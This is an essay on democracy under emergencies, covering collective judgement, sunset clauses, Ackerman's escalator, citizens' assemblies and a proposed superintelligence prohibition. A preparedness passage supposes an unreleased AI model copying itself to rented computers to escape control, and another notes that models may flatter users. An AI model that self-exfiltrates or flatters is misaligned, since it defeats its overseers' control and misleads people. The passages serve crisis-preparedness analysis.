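The first step is convincing. Porter and Gibbons cite Toby Ord's estimate that the total existential risk over the next century is about one in six, and nobody who didn't know which generation they would belong to would ignore even a tenth of that. The second step is true, but it would be true of any system, because no system is certain to be best at everything. Porter and Gibbons compare the choice to betting on horse races after seeing only one horse, a colt with three legs in casts. This is unfair to democracy, because we have already seen how it performs against some of the alternatives.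 They accept that today's democracies outperform today's non-democracies, though they suspect that liberal institutions deserve more of the credit than elections. They also cite the political scientist Stefan Wurster, who found that democracies' environmental advantage was at best limited to local and technically easy problems.

The larger difficulty is ending an experiment that fails. Suppose a country gives all the votes to the best-informed tenth of its citizens. If that tenth governs badly, the others can't vote to get their votes back. Equal voting rights help make political experiments correctable, so an experiment that removes them is unusually risky. A city could try a new system under a national parliament that can stop it, but then the country as a whole would still be a democracy.

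Some of the disagreement is about what counts as democratic. Porter and Gibbons define democracy by equal and universal voting rights, so they count legislatures chosen by lot as non-democratic. Mittiga considers assemblies chosen by lot more democratic than elected governments.

### Whether many people judge better than a few

Epistemic democrats think democracy tends to reach good decisions because many people together know more than a small group does. *Democratic Reason* (2013), by the political theorist Hélène Landemore, is one of the fullest defences of this view. It draws on mathematical results about voting and problem-solving.

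The Marquis de Condorcet, an 18th-century French mathematician, showed that if voters choose independently between two options, and each is more likely than not to be right, the majority becomes more likely to be right as the group grows. The table shows the chance that the majority is right.

| Each voter's chance of being right | 11 voters | 101 voters | 1,001 voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 63% | 84% | 99.9% |
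| 51% | 53% | 58% | 74% |
| 45% | 37% | 16% | 0.1% |

A large crowd is almost always right if its members are slightly better than a coin toss, and almost always wrong if they are slightly worse. Porter and Gibbons think most voters are probably worse than a coin toss on many important issues, including existential risk. They add that the right option is often not on the ballot. Voters also influence one another and get their news from the same sources, so a million votes contain far fewer than a million independent judgements.

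Landemore's case for discussion relies on a theorem that Lu Hong and Scott Page published in 2004. Their model resembles a team looking for the highest peak in thick fog. Each member searches in a particular way and stops when they find no higher ground, and the next member continues from there. The best individual searchers tend to use similar methods, so they get stuck in the same places. A randomly chosen team has more varied methods and may get further. In Hong and Page's simulations, where the "mountains" were random numbers arranged in a ring, random teams beat teams of the best individuals.

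The mathematician Abigail Thompson objected in 2014 that Hong and Page's theorem assumes most of what it is supposed to prove. One assumption is that, wherever the search stops short of the highest number, somebody in the population can find a higher one. A large enough random team then never gets stuck, while the team of the "best" consists in effect of copies of one person, who sometimes gets stuck. The philosopher Patrick Grim and colleagues later found that teams of the best could beat random teams when the numbers were less random, so that skill in one part of the ring was useful elsewhere. Hong and Page identified a real advantage of diversity, but they didn't show that a parliament will outperform a panel of experts.

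Rare catastrophes cause a further problem. The searchers in the model can tell immediately whether they have moved uphill, but even a very diverse group can't improve its policies if nobody can tell which changes help. Suppose a safety law is equally likely to have halved a 2% yearly chance of disaster or to have done nothing. The chance of ten years without a disaster is 90% if the law works and 82% if it doesn't, so after ten such years people should be only about 53% confident that the law works.

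Experts have the same difficulty. They develop reliable judgement mainly where they get quick and clear feedback, as weather forecasters do, and nobody gets that about extinction. This weakens the case for rule by experts as well as the case for relying on the crowd.

Wide participation helps more with the parts of a problem that people can check, such as whether an evacuation plan will work. Lazar and Wallace describe wildfires in British Columbia during which officials ignored the expertise of the Tsilhqot'in Nation, an Indigenous people with long experience of fire on its land. The Nation pressed for accountability, which helped bring about a system in which the province and local communities agree on plans and practise them in advance. Lazar and Wallace admit this system is untested.

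### A danger without a climax

In *Beyond Crisis and Emergency*, Maloy thinks the words "crisis" and "emergency" both misdescribe climate change. An emergency is a danger near its beginning, when people must react quickly to limit the damage, while a crisis is a danger near its end, when a decision will settle matters for better or worse. Climate change has been building since the 19th century, and no single decision will end it. Maloy calls it a political "epic", a long collective effort with gradual progress, obscure origins and no clear climax.

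Maloy's model is the heroine of Ernest Gaines's novel *The Autobiography of Miss Jane Pittman* more than Homer's Odysseus. She is born into slavery, lives to see the civil rights movement, and survives a century of troubles without resolving them. Maloy thinks climate change calls for similar endurance from ordinary citizens, and distrusts leaders who promise rescue through technology such as solar geoengineering.

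Treating climate change as an epic, a danger that lasts for generations, removes one argument for suspending democracy, because a temporary suspension makes little sense for such a long danger. This view also weakens the usual arguments for democracy, which emphasise quick responses to voters and new solutions to problems. Maloy finds short-term thinking in both democracies and autocracies. Elected governments focus on the next election, while autocrats have five-year plans and fear unrest over food and fuel prices.

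The proposal understates what fast action can do. Maloy writes that nobody can "stop the bleeding" because the damage will continue for at least a generation whatever people do. That is true of rising seas, but the IPCC expects warming to roughly stop once net carbon dioxide emissions reach zero. Each year of delay therefore adds avoidable warming. The proposal also doesn't fit sudden dangers such as a new virus or a missile attack.

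Maloy asks how often emergencies occur, since defenders of temporary emergency powers usually assume they are rare. If a country spends two months under emergency rule after each disaster and has one disaster every five years, it is under emergency rule about 3% of the time. With two disasters a year, that rises to a third. At that rate, rules that work for rare emergencies might make emergency government routine.

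The political theorist Bonnie Honig disputes the idea that democracy has to stop when an emergency begins. In *Emergency Politics* (2009), she argues that the focus on Schmitt's single sovereign decision hides the many smaller decisions that officials and citizens make before and during an emergency. One of her examples is Louis Post, a senior official in the US Department of Labor who had authority over deportations. In 1919 and 1920, the Justice Department arrested thousands of suspected radicals, many of them immigrants it wanted to deport. Post examined the cases and cancelled well over a thousand deportation orders, often because officials had ignored procedure. Members of Congress tried to impeach him, but he defended his decisions at a public hearing and kept his job.

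The officials who organised the arrests also had discretion, and they used it to round people up on thin evidence. Spreading decisions among many people doesn't guarantee that they will choose well. But the Justice Department needed another person's agreement to deport anyone, and that person was willing to refuse.

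## How to decide quickly and still be able to revise

Louis Post could cancel deportations in 1920 because the 1913 law that created his department contained wording he could use to claim the final decision. The check was in place before the panic began. A government with only hours to act relies heavily on what people settled beforehand. It also matters whether a quick decision expires automatically or continues until somebody manages to stop it.

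### Rehearsing the response

In *Thinking in an Emergency* (2011), Elaine Scarry, a critic of presidential control over nuclear weapons, argues that people can debate what to do before an emergency, turn the answer into a procedure, and practise it until they can carry it out without debate. She rejects the assumption, common among officials, that people in an emergency must stop thinking in order to act. Hadfield (2011), in a review also titled *Thinking in an Emergency*, explains that Scarry regards such habits as a kind of thinking that we seldom recognise.

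Her simplest example is cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR). A person whose heart stops may have only minutes to live, so bystanders have no time to debate what to do, but training lets them act without debating. Ingela Hasselqvist-Ax and colleagues studied about 30,000 cardiac arrests in Sweden, where CPR training is common. When a bystander started CPR before the ambulance arrived, 10.5% of patients were alive 30 days later, compared with 4.0% when nobody did.

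*Three Models of Emergency Politics* (Honig, 2014) describes Scarry's larger examples. Communities in Saskatchewan, Canada, sign contracts to help each other in floods, fires and droughts, and practise every year. The contracts specify who brings which tool, because otherwise everyone might bring a shovel and nobody a rope. Switzerland supports bomb shelters for all its inhabitants, while the United States built elaborate ones for its leaders. Scarry points out that a president driving to a shelter would still need ordinary people to clear the road, though nobody has asked them to agree to the plan.

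Scarry also applies the argument to war, treating the required congressional vote as a habit that peacetime debates maintain. The comparison with CPR is weaker here because people already agree on CPR as a response, whereas a vote on war is meant to slow them down because they may disagree. Rehearsal can settle who must be consulted and how to reach them quickly, but not whether a particular war is justified.

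Rehearsal also works less well when the danger is unfamiliar. Pandemic influenza topped Britain's official risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the country's plans didn't account for people without symptoms spreading COVID-19. South Korea had a more useful rehearsal. After a 2015 outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus, it changed its rules so that laboratories could use new tests quickly in an emergency. In December 2019, a few weeks before COVID-19 reached the country, its health officials practised responding to an unknown pneumonia brought from China.

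Honig contrasts Scarry's cases with AIDS, which nobody had planned for and the US government was slow to address. The activist group ACT UP protested drug trials that took longer than many patients had to live. Its members learned the science of drug development and won a say in how researchers ran the trials. They got the faster decisions they wanted partly by bringing more people into the discussion.

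In 1992 the US Food and Drug Administration formalised a faster route for drugs against serious diseases, which lets it approve a drug on early evidence if the maker runs a further trial to confirm the benefit. This builds revision into a quick decision, but the revision can be very slow. The agency approved Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature births, in 2011. In 2019 a larger trial found that it didn't work, but the maker contested its withdrawal, and the drug stayed on the market until 2023 because its approval continued by default during the dispute.

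### Agreeing on the trigger

A conditional commitment names a trigger and a response before the danger arrives. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) explains that people can agree on one without predicting when it will apply. Someone who expects AI to help build biological weapons within two years and someone who expects it in thirty can both accept that a company must tighten its security once a model is able to help build them.

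The AI companies' voluntary safety policies contain such commitments, but the thresholds differ, and outsiders cannot reliably confirm that a model has crossed one. In February 2026 Anthropic changed its policy to make any slowdown conditional on verifiable measures by its rivals. The change fits the companies' usual argument that less careful rivals would go ahead anyway, but it leaves Anthropic to decide whether its rivals have done enough just when it has the most to lose by stopping.

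People can also shift from arguing about when the danger will arrive to arguing about where to set the threshold. Even if they agree on one, the test may give wrong results. Suppose 20 models in 1,000 are dangerous, and a test catches 90% of those but also flags 5% of the harmless ones. It will flag 18 dangerous models and 49 harmless ones, so only 27% of its alarms will be correct. The first response should therefore cause little disruption and be easy to reverse, such as delaying a release for a second test. More disruptive measures should require stronger evidence.

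Mengesha and colleagues are more concerned that company commitments don't cover what governments should do. If an unreleased model copied itself to rented computers, someone would have to detect it, and an agency would have to take charge and have the legal power to make the computers' owner shut down the copy. Mengesha and colleagues propose testing a government's abilities against a wide range of AI crises instead of preparing for the most likely one.

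In the pilot, responding to some scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system required 12 of the 13 abilities assessed, and none of the 12 had a substitute. If each had a 90% chance of working, independently of the others, the chance that all 12 would work is 0.9^12, or 28%. The pilot doesn't show how prepared any real government is, because the team supplied its own ratings and covered only 13 of 65 abilities. But one of its recommendations, that governments choose a lead agency for each kind of crisis in advance, requires few resources and doesn't depend on the exact ratings. The method doesn't set triggers, so a government would still have to decide when to use the powers it had prepared.

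### Making each renewal harder

Somebody must decide that an emergency has begun, and an official who will gain power from the declaration is a poor judge of whether it is needed. The Roman Republic dealt with this by forbidding the consuls, its two chief executives, to appoint themselves dictator. A consul who declared an emergency had to hand power to someone else, for no more than six months. *The Emergency Constitution* (Ackerman 2004) reports that about ninety dictators served over three centuries and that none broke the time limit. After a gap of more than a century, Sulla and then Julius Caesar, each backed by an army, took the title and did not observe the limit.

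Ackerman thinks it would be odd for a modern country to replace its elected leader in the middle of a crisis. He would let the executive act alone very briefly and then require the legislature to approve the emergency by growing majorities, a device he calls the "supermajoritarian escalator". In a chamber of 100 members who all vote, it would work like this:

| Period | Approval needed | Members who could end it by voting no |
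|---|---|---|
| First week, or two if the legislature isn't sitting | None | None |
| Next two or three months | Majority | 50 |
| Next two months | 60% | 41 |
| Next two months | 70% | 31 |
| Every two months after that | 80% | 21 |

The early votes would restrain very little, because almost every member may support the government after a terrorist attack. The Senate, for example, passed the PATRIOT Act 98 to 1. Ackerman accepts this because members who approve the emergency at first can more easily vote to end it later without looking weak. A president who will soon need the opposition's votes also has a reason to use the powers carefully, and the governing party can't easily campaign as the nation's only defender.

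The escalator also gives the executive a stronger motive to hide its mistakes. Ackerman would therefore give opposition parties a majority on the committees that oversee emergency powers. He would also have the government fully compensate innocent people it detains, and have courts protect detainees from mistreatment and enforce the voting rules.

The design suits episodic dangers. Ackerman didn't think terrorism threatened the survival of established Western democracies, and he admitted that no legal structure would protect civil liberties through years of constant attacks. In a pandemic or a long war, 21 members could end measures that most people still needed, or demand unrelated favours for their votes. An executive could also escape the rising thresholds by declaring a new emergency on much the same facts, as Hungary's series of emergencies suggests. To prevent this, the law would have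 to treat both declarations as one emergency.

Ackerman was partly answering Oren Gross and Mark Tushnet, who had suggested that officials facing an extreme danger might do better to break the law openly and ask the public to approve afterwards. This would keep the illegal act from becoming a precedent, and officials who had acted badly could face punishment. Ackerman feared that officials who made a virtue of breaking the law would stir up more panic and keep breaking it. Tribe and Gudridge (2004), in *The Anti-Emergency Constitution*, distrusted any talk of setting aside the ordinary constitution. Their worry partly applies to Ackerman's proposal too, because special rules for detaining people without the usual evidence may make such detention look normal.

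### What happens if nobody votes

Britain and the United States both have laws that provide for regular review of emergency powers, but the laws have had very different results. The US law came first. In 1973 a Senate committee found four outdated national emergencies still in force, including one that Franklin Roosevelt had declared during the 1933 banking crisis. According to the journalist Becky Little, this led Congress to pass the National Emergencies Act of 1976, which ended the four emergencies and made any new one expire after a year unless the president renewed it.

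Britain's Coronavirus Act became law on 25 March 2020, six days after the government introduced it. Among other things, it relaxed the duties of local councils, allowed more court hearings by video, and let police detain people who might be infectious. Most of these powers were temporary.

| | Coronavirus Act 2020 | National Emergencies Act 1976 |
|---|---|---|
| Who starts the powers | Parliament, by passing the act | The president, by declaring an emergency |
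| Regular renewal | A House of Commons vote every six months | A yearly notice from the president |
| Ending them early | A majority of the Commons can force it | Congress needs the president's signature or two-thirds of both houses |
| Final date | Two years, with extensions of up to six months | None |

The check in the American law was originally much stronger, because Congress could end an emergency by a resolution that the president couldn't veto. Diamond (2026), in *One Emergency After Another*, explains that the Supreme Court ruled such resolutions unconstitutional in 1983. A president can now keep an emergency going with the support of 34 of 100 senators, whereas Ackerman's plan would eventually require 80. In 2019 Congress voted twice to end President Trump's emergency at the Mexican border, and Trump vetoed both resolutions.

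The act also requires each house to consider, every six months, a vote on ending each emergency. Congress almost entirely ignored this requirement for decades, and the emergencies continued. But in 2023 Congress passed, and President Biden signed, a resolution that ended the COVID-19 emergency a month early.

About 50 national emergencies are now in force. The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* counted 48 in 2025, and another count that summer found 51. The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* (2026) lists 33 that presidents declared between November 1979 and 14 September 2001, nine of which were still being renewed by June 2026. The oldest is over Iran. A later Iran emergency technically lapsed for two months in 2018 because of a mistimed notice, and the president then renewed it. In September 2026 Trump renewed the emergency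 over the attacks of 11 September 2001 for the 25th year in a row (Zhang, 2026, *Trump Renews Post-9/11 National Emergency for 25th Year in a Row*).

An old emergency isn't necessarily an abuse, since most of those on the list provide the legal basis for economic sanctions that may still be good policy. But a sanction no longer needs emergency powers when Congress has had 47 years to write it into ordinary law.

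The British votes were a real but weak check. The Commons renewed the Coronavirus Act by 330 to 24 in September 2020, after a 90-minute debate, and by 484 to 76 in March 2021. In October 2021 it renewed the act without a formal vote. Members could only accept or reject the temporary powers as a whole, so they couldn't vote against the detention power without also voting against the help for hospitals. Both recorded votes would have satisfied Ackerman's 80% rule, with 93% and 86% of those voting in favour. But as a share of all 650 seats, support was 51% and 74%, because many members didn't vote. Anyone drafting a supermajority rule therefore has to decide whether to count an absent member as a no.

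The votes also didn't cover England's lockdowns, which ministers imposed through regulations under a 1984 public health law. These often took effect before Parliament had debated them. In response to the September rebellion, ministers promised to hold a vote, wherever possible, before future national restrictions.

Still, ministers dropped some of the powers in 2021, including the detention power, and nearly all the rest expired in March 2022. Ministers extended a few briefly, and Parliament made remote court hearings permanent through an ordinary law. This is roughly how a sunset clause should work, because the government had to make a separate case for anything it wanted to keep. But by then the danger had faded, and the government had little reason to keep most of the powers.

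### Do sunset clauses make legislators think again?

Research on this is mostly case studies, and the record is mixed. Britain's Parliament passed the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act within days of the Birmingham pub bombings in November 1974. It kept renewing the act or replacing it with similar temporary laws until the permanent Terrorism Act 2000 replaced them. Israel's parliament can declare an emergency for up to a year and renew it by simple majority as often as it likes. When Ackerman wrote in 2004, the country had been under a state of emergency since its founding in 1948.

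Canada provides the best example of reconsideration. After the September 11 attacks, its parliament let police arrest people to prevent terrorism and let judges compel witnesses to answer questions, both for five years. In February 2007 the House of Commons voted 159 to 124 against extending the powers. Police had never made a preventive arrest under the law, so critics could argue that the country didn't need that power. But the government also lacked a majority at the time. Parliament restored both powers in 2013, when the government had a majority.

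A sunset clause therefore seems to give an opposition with enough votes a chance to revise the law, more than it changes the minds of a government's own supporters. New information helps too, as it did after Edward Snowden revealed the collection of American phone records.

Frequent reviews also take time. In the late 1970s and early 1980s, about three dozen American states passed sunset laws, under which government agencies would close unless the legislature renewed them. Richard Kearney found in 1990 that about a third of those states had repealed or suspended these laws. Reviewing every minor licensing board took a lot of work and often changed little. Sunset clauses probably work better when they cover a few important powers and each power gets its own vote.

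In *How Congress Should Constrain Emergency Powers* (2026), Somin argues that Congress now has a chance to start limiting the president's powers. EconoTimes' *Somin Urges Congress to Set Tighter Limits on U.S. Emergency Powers* (2026) reports that Somin and the legal scholar Joshua Braver want short expiry periods, congressional approval and closer review by judges. Diamond agreed in April that reform was essential but thought it almost impossible for the next three years, because Trump would veto it.

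### Courts and published evidence

Courts can strike down emergency measures without waiting for a vote, but American judges have been much more willing to ask whether a law allows a measure than whether an emergency exists. In February 2026, more than ten months after Trump announced his global tariffs, the Supreme Court struck them down because the emergency law he had relied on didn't authorise them. Diamond points out that declaring an emergency gives a president access to nearly 100 legal provisions with no meaningful limits on when they may be used, which leaves judges few standards for reviewing the president's actions.

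Trump declared a "National Energy Emergency" on the grounds that the country produced too little energy, while his administration was obstructing wind power. Diamond wants judges to look harder at such contradictions, and to demand more evidence when a government has repeatedly misled them. Some already do, including a Trump appointee who blocked the use of National Guard troops in Oregon because the president's claims were "untethered to facts". But judges know less than officials about many dangers, so if they review more closely they may stop a measure that people need. They can reduce that risk by letting an urgent measure stand for a few weeks while they examine the evidence.

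People also need to know what officials are doing with their powers. *Thinking in an Emergency*, Amnesty International USA's excerpt from Scarry's book, describes the emergency that Prime Minister Indira Gandhi declared in India in 1975. Children in a distant hill town had to stop walking to school two by two because the authorities treated it as a form of assembly. The children could see that something had changed, but most people can't see a change in surveillance or detention law unless somebody publishes figures.

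Such figures can help to correct a law, as Britain's experience with police searches shows. A 2000 law let police stop and search people in designated areas without suspicion. According to official statistics, police made about 101,000 of these searches in Great Britain in the year to March 2010, and none led to an arrest for terrorism. The government's independent reviewer of terrorism laws had repeatedly criticised how police used the power. The European Court of Human Rights ruled against it in 2010, ministers suspended it that summer, and Parliament later replaced it with a narrower one, a thorough correction that took about a decade.

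### Two climate assemblies

Even a well-informed parliament may not know what the public would accept after hearing the arguments. A citizens' assembly tries to find out by choosing ordinary people partly by lot, giving them time with experts, and asking for recommendations. France and Britain each held one on how to cut greenhouse gas emissions.

| | French Citizens' Convention for Climate | Climate Assembly UK |
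|---|---|---|
| Members | 150 | 108 |
| Meetings | October 2019 to June 2020 | January to May 2020 |
| Cost | About €5.4 million | About £520,000 |
| Cost per member | €36,000 | £4,800 |
| Who asked for it | President Emmanuel Macron | Six House of Commons committees |

Macron had promised to pass the French convention's proposals "without filter" to parliament, the voters or ministers. The convention made 149, and he immediately rejected three. In 2021 the environmental news site Reporterre calculated that the government had adopted about 10% of the proposals intact, weakened 37% and rejected 53%. The government claimed a much better record, partly because it counted measures it had changed. The convention's members gave the government's response an average grade of 3.3 out of 10.

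In Britain, parliamentary committees used the assembly's report in their work, but the government hadn't commissioned it and had made no promises about it. About 80% of assembly members wanted taxes on flying that rise as people fly more often, but ministers did not introduce them. Both assemblies were also too slow for an emergency. They needed months of preparation and then months of meetings, so their advice would be most useful before a crisis or when a parliament decides whether to renew a measure.

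The Ideas Letter suggests that an assembly's lack of power to decide may be an advantage, because its members can discuss a future emergency without a deadline. Its best example is Ireland, where an assembly spent about six months on abortion before the 2018 referendum. In the assembly, 64% of members backed abortion without restriction as to reason, and 66% of voters then voted to remove the constitutional ban. The Ideas Letter reports both results as 65% support for legalisation, but the questions were different, so the similar percentages don't prove that the assembly predicted or changed the result. The assembly did show politicians that people who had studied the subject would support a reform many politicians had thought too risky.

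There is good evidence that structured deliberation changes participants' views. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, review studies in which people learned facts, moved towards more moderate opinions and became less hostile to opponents. In one, James Fishkin and colleagues brought more than 500 American voters together for a long weekend in 2019. Republicans and Democrats moved closer together on many divisive policies, compared with a control group that didn't attend.

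The rest of the country may not follow a citizens' assembly. Climate Assembly UK invited 30,000 households, and only about 6% responded. The organisers balanced the members by age, education and concern about climate change, but people who will give up six weekends may still differ from those who won't. Everyone else sees the recommendations without the discussion that made them persuasive.

### What AI could speed up

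Enríquez and colleagues think AI could let far more people take part. A citizens' assembly usually has 50 to 200 members because it needs trained staff to lead and summarise discussions. Language models could summarise thousands of comments, translate between participants and help moderate their exchanges at little extra cost per person.

Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a related idea in Britain in 2024. Small groups wrote their opinions on political questions, and an AI system drafted statements that it predicted the whole group would support. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and the groups became less divided. But the participants didn't talk to each other, and agreeing on a statement is easier than agreeing on who should pay for a policy.

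AI could shorten the weeks that staff spend reading and drafting, but it can do less to shorten the time people need to think. Enríquez and colleagues say that understanding other views and revising one's own "cannot be compressed" without losing what makes deliberation valuable. They also warn that models may leave out minority opinions or flatter users. In a debate about AI policy, the company that supplied the summaries might also have a stake in the result. An assembly could reduce that risk by using several models and letting participants correct the summaries, but this would use up some of the time saved.

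### A prohibition until people agree

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from technology, published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The prohibition would last until there was "broad scientific consensus" that superintelligence could be developed safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". More than 100,000 people eventually signed, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the political strategist Steve Bannon.

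The statement's proposal is meant to combine urgency with consent. Governments would stop development first and hold the long discussion while the prohibition is in force. This fits the argument for acting early when a measure is reversible, because a government can lift a prohibition but may be unable to undo superintelligence. In a poll the institute published with the statement, 64% of American adults wanted no superintelligence until scientists had proved it safe, or none ever. This is evidence of support for the general idea, but respondents weren't asked to accept any particular method of enforcement.

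The statement doesn't specify who would judge whether scientists agreed, or how much public support would be enough. If lifting the prohibition took the agreement of 80% of experts, just over 20% could keep it in place. With the same threshold, Ackerman's escalator would let a minority of that size end the emergency, whereas the prohibition would continue by default.

A pause could therefore also become hard to reverse. Researchers might be unable to show that superintelligence was safe without running experiments that the pause forbade. The inspectors enforcing the pause would have jobs to protect, and governments might have other reasons to keep the power to monitor computers. If an international treaty imposed the pause, a single country might be able to block repeal. Meanwhile, people would lose any medical and economic benefits the technology could have brought.

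Pauses in scientific research have been lifted before. In July 1974 leading biologists called for a halt to some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. The following February, scientists at a conference in Asilomar, California, agreed that most of this work could resume under safety rules. In 2014 the US government stopped funding certain experiments that could make viruses more dangerous, and in 2017 it lifted the pause under a new review system. In both cases researchers who wanted to continue had a strong influence on the outcome, and they could propose specific precautions.

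A short pause can last much longer than planned. In 2005 Swiss voters approved a five-year moratorium on growing genetically modified crops, and parliament has extended it repeatedly, so it is now more than 20 years old. Parliament could still end it, so it isn't strictly locked in. It may have lasted because many voters still want it, or because few people notice what they lose by it.

Because building superintelligence may be irreversible, it seems safer to keep a prohibition on it in force by default, with a guaranteed vote every six months in which a simple majority could end it. If the prohibition instead expired every two years unless legislators renewed it, a company could buy chips and wait for the date, and a deadlocked parliament might let it lapse by accident, as Congress did with Section 215 of the Patriot Act in 2020. Regulators could publish the tests they would accept as evidence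 of safety and allow the research needed to pass them. The powers to inspect companies could still have an expiry date, so that legislators who wanted to keep the prohibition would have to consider how much surveillance it required.
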